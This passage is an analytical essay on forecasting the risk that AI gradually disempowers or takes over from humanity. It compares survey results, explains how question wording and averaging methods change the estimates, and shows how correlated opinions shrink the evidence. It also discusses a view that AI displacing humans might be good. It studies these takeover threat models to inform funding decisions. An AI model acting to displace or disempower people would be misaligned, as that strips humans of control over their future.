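This question covers much more than gradual disempowerment. It doesn't require anyone to die, and it includes sudden takeovers. As one of the researchers later acknowledged, it also includes futures in which people choose to follow AI advisers that serve them well. It is unclear whether it includes people who gradually merge with AI. Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad, so the dates don't show how much harm anyone expected.

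The sceptics and the worried group both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. The sceptics' later date therefore had little to do with doubts about AI's intelligence. Some sceptics expected the remaining tasks to matter a great deal, or thought robots would lag behind. The median sceptic also saw a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the worried group. These reasons resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's more than Davidson's.

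The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The worried group placed most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries, so part of their disagreement is about when AI will do great harm rather than whether it will. The outcomes covered were extinction, a halving of the population, and average wellbeing below 4 out of 10, so the estimates still leave out a future in which people are comfortable but powerless.

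Answers can also depend heavily on how researchers phrase the question. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They gave an even chance of full automation by 2047 when asked about tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations. Critics have also questioned whether AI researchers have any special knowledge of what AI will do to society.

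*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a more extreme case. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when a survey asked for a percentage. It was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when the survey asked for odds of 1 in some number and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. If people have no stable number in mind, their answers may depend on the format of the question.

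The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a newer survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about the chance that some of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism. That is closer to power concentration than to gradual disempowerment, because a dictator still has influence. A question about gradual disempowerment would have to specify what people must lose and how anyone would know they had lost it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

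| Who | Answer | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | A tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe | Everyone loses power although researchers have solved alignment | None |
| Forum commenter | About 40% | Gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and loss of democracy | None |
| Duvenaud | 70–80% | Almost everything he values is destroyed | 2100 |
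| Researchers surveyed in 2020 | 10–12.5% | The slow scenario was the cause, assuming an AI catastrophe has happened | None |
| Worried group in Rosenberg and colleagues | 2045 | AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | The answer is itself a date |
| Sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues | 2450 | The same | The answer is itself a date |

A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who had collected many such estimates, warned that most of them "aren't directly comparable". Averaging the numbers in this table would not give the probability of any particular outcome.

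### Multiplying three judgements

A funder still has to decide whether to pay for work on the problem. One way to do so is to break the decision into three judgements:

reduction in risk = chance of the outcome × chance that it is catastrophic if it happens × share of that risk the work removes

All three estimates have to be about the same outcome, and the last has to be about a specific amount of work, such as five researchers for three years. It also helps to argue for each number separately. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path. For example, a study showing that ministries are handing decisions to AI would be evidence about how likely the outcome is, but not about how bad it would be.

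Suppose that three funders are considering the same project. Their numbers are invented and are nobody's real estimates.

| Funder | Chance of the outcome | Chance that it is catastrophic | Share of the risk removed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.0064 |
| Doubter | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.00024 |
| Optimist | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The pessimist thinks the project would prevent a catastrophe in 64 out of 10,000 possible futures. The optimist's figure is 5 and the doubter's is between 2 and 3.

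The doubter and the optimist both give the project a low priority, the doubter because she thinks the outcome would be terrible but probably won't happen, and the optimist because he thinks it may well happen but would probably be fine. If new evidence of automation raised the doubter's chance of the outcome to 0.4, her result would rise from 0.00024 to 0.0032. The same evidence would hardly affect the optimist, who already expects the outcome. His result would rise to 0.004 if he found a reason to raise his estimate that the outcome would be bad from 0.1 to 0.8.

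The share of the risk that the work removes is the hardest number to estimate, and it can matter most. Even if the pessimist were certain that the outcome would happen and would be catastrophic, her result would only triple, to 0.02. But if she put the share at 0.02% instead of 2%, her result would fall a hundredfold. Nobody has measured this share for any real project. Duvenaud thinks progress is much harder to make on gradual disempowerment than on preventing takeovers, and Davidson's argument for waiting is a reason to lower the estimate for work done now.

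### How to average the results

The funders might average their three results. The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by three) is about 0.0024, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is about 0.0009. If spending the same money on preventing AI takeovers could reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015, the funders would favour work on gradual disempowerment if they used the arithmetic mean and work on takeovers if they used the geometric mean.

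The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think one of the three funders is right and each is equally likely to be. But the pessimist's estimate makes up about 90% of the total, so if she has exaggerated, the mean will be far too high. The geometric mean makes more sense if you think all three results are rough guesses at one true number, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. However, a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are.

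The choice of mean also matters for real forecasts. The final medians in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues were 20% and 0.12%, which have an arithmetic mean of about 10% and a geometric mean of about 1.5%.

It is also safer to average people's final estimates than their inputs. Suppose one person thinks the outcome is 90% likely and has a 10% chance of being catastrophic if it happens, while another thinks it is 10% likely and has a 90% chance of being catastrophic if it happens. Each of them puts the chance of a catastrophe at 9%. If we average their inputs first, we get 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, even though both people's estimates were 9%.

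One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on a theory, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another commenter thought this was probably right, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This commenter thought it strong evidence against such an argument if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records.

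The forecasters' records are a good reason to take them seriously, but most evidence about such forecasts covers geopolitical questions over periods of up to two years. Nobody knows how well forecasting skill carries over to questions about 2100, let alone 2450. Skill at predicting events also doesn't justify giving the forecasters extra weight on whether people's loss of influence would be bad.

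### When someone thinks the outcome is good

So far, the calculation counts every non-catastrophic version of the outcome as neutral. The optimist gives these versions a 90% chance, and like Barnett, he might think they would be better than a world where people had stayed in charge.

Count a catastrophe as a loss of 1, and suppose that he counts the good version as a gain of 0.2. The expected loss if the outcome happens is then

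0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08

A negative loss is a gain, so he now expects the outcome to be good on balance. When he multiplies by his other two numbers, he gets

0.5 × (−0.08) × 0.01 = −0.0004

His forecast hasn't changed, but he now thinks the project would do slight harm because it would help prevent something good. In his estimate, the project goes from helpful to harmful once he considers the good version more than a ninth as good as a catastrophe would be bad.

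With his new result, the arithmetic mean for the three funders is still positive, at about 0.0021. But suppose he expects the good version to contain an enormous number of happy AIs and counts it as a gain of 10. His result becomes −0.0445 and the mean becomes about −0.013, so he outweighs the other two by claiming that more is at stake. We can't use the geometric mean instead, because it doesn't work with a mixture of positive and negative numbers.

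This is a problem of moral uncertainty, which is doubt about what is good rather than about what will happen. Probabilities share a scale from 0 to 1, but people have not agreed on a scale for comparing what the future is worth to someone who cares about human self-government with what it is worth to someone who wants the largest possible sum of happiness. If a funder were 51% confident in one moral view and 49% confident in another, acting only on the likelier view would mean ignoring the second, however much was at stake if it were true.

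She could also look for work that both views support. Only work that tries to stop people from losing influence is good on one view and harmful on the other. Barnett wants people to stay safe and prosperous, so he could support research into how the law might protect their property after AIs become more powerful. He could also support an index of human influence, because people would want to know whether the change he hopes for was happening peacefully. Someone unsure whether he is right has a further reason to support work that keeps the change reversible.

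### Why ten opinions may count as two

A long list of people who agree can look like strong evidence, but it is much weaker if they all rely on the same assumption. Suppose that ten researchers each put the chance of gradual disempowerment at 40%, and all of them take for granted that AI will soon do nearly every job. If we think that assumption has only a 50% chance of being true, and that otherwise the chance of gradual disempowerment is 2%, our own estimate should be

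0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21

It would be the same if only one researcher had said 40%, because the other nine add nothing on the point we doubt.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth. If n people are equally reliable, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical), the average of their answers is as accurate as the average of

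n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. When ρ is 0.5, ten people are worth about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are still worth slightly less than two.

Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of this kind of dependence. For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered this question said it wouldn't affect their forecast. The sceptics cared more about whether other superforecasters would become worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect their peers to change their minds only if surprising new information appears. That would be sensible, but the members of a group may still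 all be right or wrong together.

The number of people on each side of that study doesn't show how common their views are, either. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the sceptics partly because those participants had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and looked for worried participants they expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the worried participants. If the organisers had invited 20 sceptics and two worried people, the average would have been far lower without any new evidence about AI.

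The debate about gradual disempowerment has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Duvenaud, Krueger, Kulveit and Douglas have defended the idea in public, but they wrote the original paper together, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had reached the idea independently. Davidson doubts their conclusion that everyone could lose power, but he shares their assumption that AI will make human work unnecessary. If that assumption is wrong, all five will have to revise their estimates.
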